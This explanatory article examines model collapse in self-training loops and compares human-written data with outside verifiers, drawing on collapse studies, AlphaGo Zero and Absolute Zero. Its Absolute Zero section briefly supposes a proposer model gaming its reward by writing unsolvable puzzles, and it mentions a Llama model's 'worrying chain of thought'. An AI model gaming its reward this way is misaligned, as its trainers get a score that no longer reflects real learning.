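# Human-written text or contact with the world: what keeps models trained on their own output stable

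## How a model is trained on its own output

Model collapse is the worsening of a generative model (one that produces text, images or other data) over repeated rounds of training on model-generated data. Rare cases disappear from the output first, and later the output becomes less varied or stops making sense. The problem has become a practical concern because models now produce a growing share of the training data for new models. Developers unknowingly collect some of this data from the web and generate the rest on purpose, often because human data have run short.

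Experiments on self-training have had mixed results. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessors, and its predictions of real text got worse. But in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu found that self-training works in fields such as code and mathematics, where answers can be checked. Researchers disagree about why the results differ.

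### Learning from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "understand" might become "un", "der" and "stand", to borrow an example from Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of these. For three tokens,

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

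Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training text as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Perplexity, a common score for the result, measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model does about as badly as if it were picking evenly among 34 tokens at every step.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. If a wrong date appears in the training text more often than the right one, and the context does not distinguish them, the best-fitting model gives the wrong date the higher probability.

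A model produces text by drawing a token from its probabilities, appending it and repeating. Developers usually adjust the probabilities before each draw. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer, which tends to give cleaner but less varied output. The text can therefore be less varied than the model's original probabilities would produce, even before any model is trained on it.

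Synthetic data are training data that a model produced. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) excludes the output of physics simulations from this category. The distinction is worth keeping because a simulator computes its results from equations, while a generative model reproduces patterns it found in earlier data.

### One round of the loop

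In a self-training loop, researchers repeat three steps. They train a model on the current data, draw samples from it, and build the next training set from those samples and any other available data. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) set out these steps as a short algorithm in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*. One pass through the steps is a round, which many papers call a generation. Some researchers train a new model from scratch every round, as Briesch and colleagues did, while others continue training an existing one.

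Most of the disagreement about collapse concerns the last step, building the next training set. There are three main ways to do it.

- **Replacing.** The new samples are the whole of the next training set, and the old data go.
- **Accumulating.** The new samples join everything from earlier rounds, including the original data. If every batch is the same size, the original data make up a tenth of the total after nine additions.
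- **Adding fresh outside data.** Each round brings in new data from the original source alongside the model's samples. Developers do something like this whenever they collect the web again.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) distinguished replacing old data from accumulating it, and found that accumulation kept the error bounded in most of their tests. Alemohammad and colleagues introduced the loop with fresh data. These methods can be combined, as in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, where Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse a loop that keeps all old data and also receives some new real data each round, without labels showing which data are real. Accumulation alone preserves the original data but adds no new information about the world.

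### Rewards, verifiers and self-play

So far the model has copied its samples indiscriminately. Many self-training systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score often comes from a verifier, which accepts or rejects outputs and can be a program that runs the model's code, a proof checker, a person or another model. (Chen and colleagues reserve the word for checks guaranteed to be sound and call the others judges.) In self-play the model also supplies its own tasks or opponents. A language model may act as both proposer, inventing problems, and solver, answering them. Some of these systems are called "zero-data" because nobody supplies them with problems, but they still start from a base model (the model as it stood before the loop began),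 which developers have usually trained on a very large body of mostly human text.

A verifier changes what the model can learn in the training loop by adding an outside signal, meaning information that does not come from the model's own outputs or confidence. Suppose a model writes ten proofs, a proof checker passes two, and the developer trains the model on those two. The model wrote all the training data, but the checker determined which proofs were included. If the developer had instead kept the two proofs to which the model gave the highest probability, the signal would have been internal.

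### Collapse in 100 numbers

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with far less variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

Both stages appear in a loop simple enough to work out by hand. We start with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and draw 100 numbers from it. We then fit a new normal distribution to those numbers by maximum likelihood, so its mean is their average and its variance is their average squared distance from that average. Then we draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, and fit again.

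The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. The average of a sample is the point that lies closest to its members in squared distance, so distances from it are a little shorter than distances from the true mean. For n samples the expected shortfall is a factor of exactly (n − 1)/n, which for 100 samples is 0.99. One fit with a 1% error would trouble nobody. In the loop, each fit starts from the last one's result, and the factors multiply:

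| Rounds | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

The tails shrink long before the curve as a whole looks narrow. A value three units or more from the mean occurs about once in 370 draws under the original curve, but only about once in 1.4 million under a normal curve with variance 0.37.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians routinely do, does not prevent the collapse. It removes the shortfall and keeps the expected variance at its starting value forever, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in an individual run still goes to zero with probability one, as Shumailov and colleagues had also shown. This happens because chance errors multiply. A quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of where it began, although the two changes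 average zero. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. For the same reason, the table above understates the loss in a typical run. With the maximum-likelihood formula, such a run has about 13% of its variance left after 100 rounds, not 37%.

The mean also drifts. Each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount, and nothing corrects these errors. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs of such a loop with 100 samples a round. The standard deviation went to zero in all of them, but the means settled at different values. The loop therefore ends with almost no spread around a mean that is probably wrong.

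The number of samples and the way they are drawn both greatly affect how fast the variance shrinks. More samples slow the shrinkage. With n samples per round, the expected variance takes about n rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value, so a million samples would take about a million rounds. Tilted sampling speeds the shrinkage up. Alemohammad and colleagues model the tilt by drawing from a curve with a reduced variance. If that reduction is 10% a round, ten rounds shrink the variance slightly more than a hundred rounds did before.

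In text, the survival of a rare word depends on its own count, so the total number of samples can be misleading. Suppose a model matches the word frequencies of a large training set exactly, and a sample of the same size is drawn from it. A word that occurred once in the training set has about a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, while a word that occurred ten times has about a one in 22,000 chance. Under replacement, a missing word never returns, because the next model gives it probability zero. Suresh and colleagues find that the time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred at the start, and they conclude that frequent words could survive a very large number of rounds.

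These examples involve only sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other kinds of error that affect real models. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when one bell curve has to fit two humps, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Either can harm a real model much sooner than the arithmetic above suggests.

A model's output can also collapse while becoming more correct, so a test of correctness alone can miss the collapse. Briesch and colleagues trained small language models on logical expressions that all evaluated to "true". In their replacing loop, the share of correct expressions dropped by about 20% at first, then rose until every expression was correct by the sixth round. Variety fell throughout, and by round 39 the output had shrunk to a single point.

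Partly for this reason, the word "collapse" has no settled meaning. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for error that keeps growing, took the same curve as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Some of the disagreement over whether collapse is inevitable comes from such differences in definition and would disappear if everyone named the quantity they had measured.

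### What human text brings with it

A harder disagreement concerns the remedy. Where rare cases matter, Shumailov and colleagues write, one needs "real human-produced data". Turgeman and Tirer describe the alternative to a model's own output as "real, independently sourced data". Ordinary web text from before the arrival of chatbots fits both descriptions, so an experiment that merely adds or removes such text cannot show which of them matters. Text of that sort supplies at least four things together:

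- **A human author.** A person chose the words.
- **A record of contact with the world.** Someone read the thermometer, ran the program or lost the match, and the text carries a trace of the result.
- **Statistical independence from the model.** The accidents in the text have nothing to do with the model's own errors. In the example of the bell curve, 100 new draws from the original distribution would pull the fit back towards the truth, whoever or whatever made the draws.
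- **Human values and conventions.** Text shows what people praise and forbid, how they argue, and what they accept as a good answer.

The "real data" in these experiments is not always written by people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories as the "real" text in their language experiments, a collection of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories were independent of the much smaller models in the loop, but anything they conveyed about the world or human values came secondhand. Briesch and colleagues generated their original data with a short program. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the point to a theoretical network of models that learn from one another, where a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the source of that data is itself stable.

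Text credited to a human need not record facts or be independent of the model. A novel may record no facts, and a paid worker may submit a chatbot's answer as their own. Briesch and colleagues note that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, already use language models in their work. A temperature log has no human author, but it records the world independently of the model. However, a model could not learn manners from it.

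A verifier adds information without necessarily adding any text. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) treats both verifiers and fresh real data as new external information that can keep a model trained on its own output from degrading. If that grouping is right, human authorship may matter less than whether the information comes from outside the model.

There are three answers to which of the four keeps the loop stable. The first is that a model needs a continuing supply of text written by people, and goes wrong without it. The second is that any outside signal is enough, such as a program's result, a proof check or a sensor reading, as long as the model cannot set it. The third is that data management matters most, so a loop stays stable if it keeps enough of its old data or mixes in new data in the right proportion, and collapses if it does not.

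The three explanations of what keeps a model stable lead to different predictions for a mathematics model that trains for years on its own proofs, with a sound checker and no new human text. If stability comes from human text, the model should eventually decay, however good the checker is. If an outside signal is enough, its proofs should stay correct, though the checker's verdicts alone would not keep them varied or worth reading. If the mix of training data matters most, the outcome should depend on what the developer did with the old proofs.

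## The case for human-written text

The view that models need a continuing supply of human text rests on what that text contains rather than anything special about human authorship. People report what happened this morning, express odd opinions, write in dialect, and explain hobbies that interest a few hundred readers. A model learns the common parts of this material well and the rare parts badly, so its output contains too little of the rare parts. Training on that output cannot restore them, so on this view the missing material has to come from people.

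The statistical value of new data depends on whether they share the model's errors, which nobody can determine just by reading them. It is often easier to establish where a text came from. A page archived in 2019, for example, cannot contain the mistakes of a model trained in 2025. Provenance is therefore a practical test of independence, though independence is what ultimately matters. Human text is also the only large outside source for most of what language covers.

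### The experiment in *Nature*

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov and colleagues. They trained OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on test articles fell from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block with 64 more, and trained the next model on those continuations. They did this for nine rounds and ran the whole experiment five times.

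When the later training sets contained no original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Another version mixed a random tenth of the original data back in at every round, and the models got only slightly worse. That version also made ten passes over the training data instead of five, so the retained tenth was not the only difference.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real articles continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture, while the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Across the rounds, the models produced more and more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Repetition alone does not explain the decline. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original runs.

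Some of the damage probably came from their use of beam search, which tracks several possible continuations and keeps the most probable one, and so discards rare wording from the start. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared beam search with other methods in a similar loop, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million weights. With beam search, perplexity rose over nine rounds from 29 to 78 for GPT-2 and from 13 to 89 for SmolLM2. When tokens were drawn directly from the model's probabilities, GPT-2 still reached 59, but SmolLM2's perplexity barely rose, from 13.4 to 14.8, even though the only human text in its training data was the opening half of each passage, which served as the prompt.

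### One synthetic example in a thousand

Although a tenth of the original data helps a lot, even a small amount of synthetic text can do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that as little as one synthetic example per thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Their proof concerns linear regression, where a learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of several inputs. The real examples follow one set of weights, w₁, and the synthetic examples follow another, w₂. In the main case the inputs have the same normal distribution in both, and the gap between w₁ and w₂ does not shrink as more data arrive. The learner fits a single set of weights to everything. If a share p of the data is synthetic and there is plenty of data, the fit settles between the two:

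ŵ ≈ (1 − p) · w₁ + p · w₂ = w₁ + p · (w₂ − w₁).

The learner's weights are therefore off by p times the gap. Its squared error on real data cannot fall below about

p² · c²,

where c² is the error it would have after training on unlimited synthetic data alone. More data will not lower this floor unless the synthetic share falls too.

The floor can be very low, however, because it depends on the square of the synthetic share. If half the data are synthetic, the floor is c²/4. If a tenth are synthetic, it is c²/100, and if one example in a thousand is synthetic, it is c²/1,000,000. If c² and the random noise in the labels both equal 1, a learner with only clean data would need about a million examples per input to reach that last floor. "Collapse" in this theorem means that the error stops falling at some level, which may be too low for anyone to notice. The theorem also describes only one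 round of training on mixed data, so it does not show errors building up over repeated rounds.

Another result in the same paper supports the human-text view more strongly. Dohmatob and colleagues find that giving real examples more weight does not generally remove the floor. A more elaborate method, which mixes in real data over many steps, can reduce the problem, but it needs a supply of real data that grows at least as fast as the synthetic data, which a fixed archive could not provide for long.

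### Self-training with OLMo-2

Researchers have often dismissed such results because the models were tiny or the theory was simple. Studies that report successful self-training tend to use stronger models and carefully written prompts and filters, and to score the models on tasks instead of perplexity. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences by using capable models with a deliberately simple loop and measuring both perplexity and task scores.

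The models were the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose developers have published the training data. In each round, the model generated one billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in its original training corpus. The table shows the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading after three rounds, along with the perplexity on the original corpus.

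| Model | Prompt | Score before | Score after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | None | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

Every run ended slightly worse on both measures, although the unprompted 13B model's perplexity improved to 9.32 in the first round before it worsened.

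Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the text. They had the 7B model write three times as much as they needed, sorted the results by the model's own perplexity, and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, so even the best of the three only matched the base model. Perplexity on the original corpus got worse in all three cases. This is roughly what one would expect, since the filter used no information from outside the model.

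To check that the training procedure itself was not at fault, they ran one round on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers had prepared for its second stage of training. The 7B model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6, against 59.7 when it trained on its own text. The 13B model stayed at 65.3, against 64.5 with its own text. Perplexity fell for both models with the prepared corpus and rose for both with self-generated text. For the larger model, then, the outside text prevented a loss in the average score without producing a gain. (A further run, on text from the first-stage corpus, supposedly lifted the 7B model to 66.3, above the base 13B model. That figure is hard to believe for so little extra training, and the perplexity beside it is identical to the one for the other corpus, so the table may contain an error.)

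The results fit the human-text view less well on the cause of the damage. If lost variety were the cause, scores should have fallen as variety did. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar the texts in each batch were to one another and found no consistent relation to the scores. Quality declined more clearly. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the unprompted 7B model's text with passages from the original corpus, it chose the model's text in 11% of pairs in the first round and 1.4% by the third. But average similarity is a crude measure of whether rare cases are missing, and three rounds may be too few for the loss to show.

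### How much human text is enough?

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) looks for the ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps a training loop stable. Their loop keeps all its data, and each step adds some model-generated items and some from a fixed human source. The ratio μ is the number of human items added for each synthetic one.

Let θ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to every possible outcome, and θ₀ the corresponding list for the human source. Over many steps, the model moves according to

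dθ/dt = [τ(θ) − θ] + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε.

Here τ(θ) denotes the temperature-adjusted probabilities, and ε is training error. The bracket is zero at temperature 1. Below 1, it carries the tilt towards common outcomes into the next model, while the μ term pulls the model back towards the human source.

The theorem gives a ratio that guarantees the model will end up close to a stable point. If training error is negligible, the guarantee requires μ to be at least about

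2 / (T · θ_min · δ),

where T is the temperature, δ is the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data, and θ_min is the lowest probability in the model's list at the stable point. Rare outcomes drive this number up very quickly. At temperature 1, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the guarantee takes two million human items for every synthetic one.

Marchi and colleagues conclude that earlier work made the required ratio look too low, because it used ordinary straight-line distance to compare distributions. That distance can shrink towards zero as the number of outcomes grows, even between two distributions that have no outcome in common. They use the Fisher–Rao distance instead,

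d(p, q) = arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which always puts two such distributions a right angle apart. On this measure, they suggest a ratio that grows slightly faster than the number of outcomes to the power 2.5. Doubling the number of outcomes would then multiply the human data needed per synthetic item by more than five.

These ratios are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work, even though the paper presents its result as a minimum. For a fair coin at temperature 0.9, the formula gives about nine human tosses for every synthetic toss, but solving the case directly gives a threshold of about one human toss for every nine synthetic ones. The model's own samples enlarge a small bias at a rate of 1/T − 1, or about 0.11, and human tosses reduce it at a rate of μ, so any ratio μ above 0.11 brings the coin back to fair. At temperature 1, with no training error, any steady supply of human tosses is enough.

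The theorem supports the general idea that a steady supply of outside data can keep a model stable when it trains on its own output, and the equation shows why lower temperatures require more of that data. Neither establishes how much human text a developer should buy.

### Finding and keeping human text

Text that is certainly human is becoming harder to find. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages, and in over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In samples from 2026, the share was about 9% on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

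The higher figure is uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web, according to Pew Research Center's notes on its methods. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. The threshold includes pages that AI only edited, so a flagged page may still have a human author. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) mentions a higher estimate from a study by the firm Graphite Growth, suggesting that AI now writes as many online articles as people do.

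This text also appears to have common stylistic patterns. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and Oxford commas 63% more frequent. Punctuation matters little in itself, but the change shows how a few widely used models can push a large body of text in the same direction, whereas millions of people writing separately are less likely to all make the same mistake.

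The simplest remedy is to preserve web archives from before the spread of chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues think that developers who already hold such data may have a lasting advantage over newcomers. An archive from 2021 is almost entirely human-written, but it doesn't cover later events and never grows. Shumailov and colleagues also want a continuing supply of new text that no language model wrote, and suggest that AI developers share information about where online content came from.

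Developers could also try to detect synthetic text after collecting it. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate the probability q that a machine had written a given text. It classified about 95% of texts correctly when they resembled its training examples, and 86% when the subjects and the model were new to it. Instead of deleting suspicious texts, they drew a new training set from the whole pool and gave each text a weight proportional to

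(1 − q)ᵇ,

with b at least 1, so that texts that were probably human appeared more often.

They tested the weighted selection for nine rounds on pools of half human and half synthetic text. Models trained on the whole pool got worse, while those trained on the weighted selection did not. GPT-2's final perplexity was 26% lower with weighting than without when its text was sampled directly from the model's probabilities, but the improvement was between 1% and 5% in the three other tests with equal halves.

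The weighted selection even did better than a perfect filter that removed every synthetic text. This suggests that some synthetic texts were worth keeping, which weakens the case for using only human text. But the comparison was not quite even, because the weighted training set, which included repeats, was 1.5 times the size of the pool, while the perfect filter left only half the pool. More direct tests are needed to determine whether provenance is a good rule for selecting data.

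On the open web, a detector would reduce contamination but not end it. Suppose that 35% of new pages are synthetic and the detector misclassifies 14% of each kind. If a developer discards every flagged page, about 8% of the remaining pages will be synthetic, and 14% of the human pages will be gone. The error rate could also rise as models change. *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews the experiments that document collapse and notes that none offers a procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is safe to use.

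Watermarking would shift the work of identifying generated text to the companies that run the models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text that software can later recognise. The encyclopedia article *Model collapse* lists watermarks and detectors as ways to filter training data. Watermarks only identify text from models whose developers choose to add them, so the absence of one does not show that a person wrote the text.

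### Authorship and independence

The main objection to the human-text view is that these experiments never vary authorship alone. In their training loops, Shumailov and colleagues and Drayson and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the starting point, the only outside data in later rounds, and the standard for judging the result. Putting articles back into the training set therefore also made it more like the test, which could have lowered perplexity no matter who wrote the articles. A model that wrote true sentences in an unfamiliar style would have scored badly.

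Nakamura and colleagues partly avoid the problem with the measure, because their six tests have right answers. Their control run shows that a prepared corpus from elsewhere was better for the models than their own unfiltered text, but it cannot show whether an equally good corpus, also from outside the models but without human authors, would have worked as well.

The mathematics doesn't support this case, because neither theorem contains a variable for authorship. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing, so data from a careless human annotator could count as synthetic. The "real" text in their language-model experiments was BabiStories, a set of children's stories written by the language model Mixtral. Marchi and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human data" in their paper means data from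 any fixed external distribution.

Defenders of human text can reply that they only ever meant provenance as a practical stand-in for independence. That is reasonable for ordinary web text, where a better indicator is seldom available. But this reply gives up the stronger claim that a model trained on its own output must fail without human writing. It also leaves room for other explanations of what keeps such a model stable, such as the accumulation of old data, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit.

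Nakamura and colleagues attribute successful self-training in other studies to pipelines, designed by people, that "inject external intelligence", and do not conclude that it depends on human-written data. They did not build such a pipeline, so their explanation is an inference from how the other studies were set up. If it is correct, people can supply what the loop needs by choosing the tasks or writing a program that checks the answers, without writing any of the training text.

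## The case for checks by games, programs and proofs

Supporters of the second answer hold that a model can keep training on its own output as long as a reliable outside signal determines what counts as success. In their view, it does not matter who wrote the training text.

In the earlier example, a model wrote ten proofs and a checker passed two. If a developer trained the next model on all ten, it would learn to produce the same mixture of correct and incorrect proofs. Training it only on the two correct ones would probably make it better than the model that wrote them.

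However, a checker can only choose among the answers it receives, so a question the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the training set. A question it always gets right teaches it very little. The loop therefore also needs a way to find better answers than the model's usual ones, and a steady supply of questions of the right difficulty.

### Silver and Sutton's argument about data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), is the manifesto for this view. They predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing the results. They expect the amount of such data to eventually far exceed the amount of human data used today.

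They first argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that progress from human data alone is slowing, but cite no figures. Existing text also doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

Synthetic exercises generated by a fixed procedure soon become too easy for a model that is improving, so Silver and Sutton want a source of data that gets better as the model does. Experience can be such a source. For example, a Go program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent every time it improves.

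While researchers who study collapse worry about a model that learns only from itself, Silver and Sutton worry about one that learns only from people, which they call an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They suggest that a model trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas when the results did not fit.

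The essay allows for human involvement. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. A cook's report that a cake tasted good can therefore count as an outside signal, and the essay's proposed rewards rely partly on such reports.

### Go and chess from the rules alone

The earliest strong evidence comes from board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that early versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves.

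Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave the program the rules of Go, including how a game ends and is scored. They also built in the shape of the board and that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The program had no examples of good play, and its first moves were random.

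Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search produced better move probabilities than the neural network did unaided. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the search's improved list, while v is the result that the network predicted and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term makes the network copy the search. The first corrects its predictions against the final score, which the network cannot set.

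So the network learned from its own games, but the moves in them were much better than those it would choose without search. The final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero also discarded its old data. It trained on the most recent 500,000 games, and since it played 4.9 million in its first three days, the earliest ones dropped out long before the end. Replacing the data in this way destroyed the distribution in the bell-curve example, but AlphaGo Zero improved steadily, partly because the rules of Go determined the winner of every new game. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. This gave every legal move some chance of being tried, so a neglected move could return, unlike a word that has disappeared from a replacing loop.

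After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same basic algorithm but began by learning from human games and also used hand-designed features, so this match did not isolate the effect of the human data.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted both human moves and the winners of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, could beat it within 24 hours of training. A test of how well each program predicted human play would have ranked the weaker player first. Perplexity on human text, the measure used in many collapse experiments, could mislead in the same way if the aim is skill rather than resemblance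 to people.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. During training it discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings without having seen any of them. Some of the knowledge in centuries of chess games follows from the rules, so a computer could recover it from them. People's habits were harder to recover, as the Go network's weaker predictions of professional moves show.

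### Absolute Zero

Language models have no single game to play, so someone or something has to supply their tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent programming exercises and solve them, and checked its work by running the code in Python. Each exercise consists of a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. Training repeats four steps.

1. As proposer, the model sees some earlier exercises and writes a new program and an input. The prompt asks it to make them different from the examples.
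2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. If it passes, Python's output completes the exercise, which joins a growing store.
3. As solver, the model sees part of the exercise and has to infer what is missing.
4. Python checks the answer. Both roles receive rewards, and training adjusts the single set of weights that they share.

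A program might sort a list and remove repeated numbers, so that running it in Python on the input 3, 1, 3 returns 1, 3. If the solver gets the program and the input, it has to predict the output. If it gets the program and the output, it has to find an input that produces that output, and 3, 1 would be as good an answer as the original.

In the third kind of exercise, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes a program from the store and writes several new inputs for it, along with a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the inputs with their outputs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the hidden half. This discourages the solver from just listing the answers it has seen.

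Zhao and colleagues supplied just one exercise to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have begun without it. To steer the proposer towards useful exercises, they have the solver try each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

If the solver never succeeds, the proposer gets nothing. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and if it always succeeds, the reward is again zero. Without the zero for hopeless exercises, the proposer could earn full marks by writing puzzles that nobody could solve. (The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one, or a full point if the answer is in the wrong format. The proposer also loses points for invalid exercises.)

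This reward is highest for the hardest exercise that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and only 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The reward also depends on luck, because a solver that can do an exercise a quarter of the time has about a 10% chance of failing all eight attempts, in which case the proposer gets nothing.

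The model chooses the question, but the correct answer comes from running the program in Python, and that result is the outside signal. If the model had written the answers itself, it would have been trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used in training. Qwen2.5-Coder is Alibaba's family of models specialised for programming, and Llama 3.1 is a general model from Meta. The average score gives coding and mathematics equal weight.

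| Base model | Average before | Average after | Coding gain | Mathematics gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Larger Qwen models gained more than smaller ones. On exercises like those used in training, the two larger models kept improving beyond 200 training steps, while the smallest appeared to level off. The weaker Llama model gained the least. It also produced a worrying chain of thought, which is more relevant to its values than to its skill.

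The 7B Qwen coder scored 50.4, higher than every comparable model trained on tasks that people had selected. The nearest, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from that version. Several models trained on human-selected mathematics problems also beat the coder in mathematics, and its coding average of 61.6 barely exceeded the best rival's 61.3. These results suggest that self-made exercises with a sound checker did about as well as human-selected ones, which is remarkable for a loop that began with a single trivial program.

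Further tests with the general 7B model suggest that variety matters. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they stopped showing it past exercises that new ones should differ from, the average fell to 43.8. They think the past exercises may help the model cover a wider range of problems. The checker ensured that the answers were correct in both cases, so correctness alone does not explain how much the model learned.

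### Proofs that no person had written

Mathematics offers an even stricter check. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, verifies that each proof is valid. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean through reinforcement learning modelled on AlphaZero.

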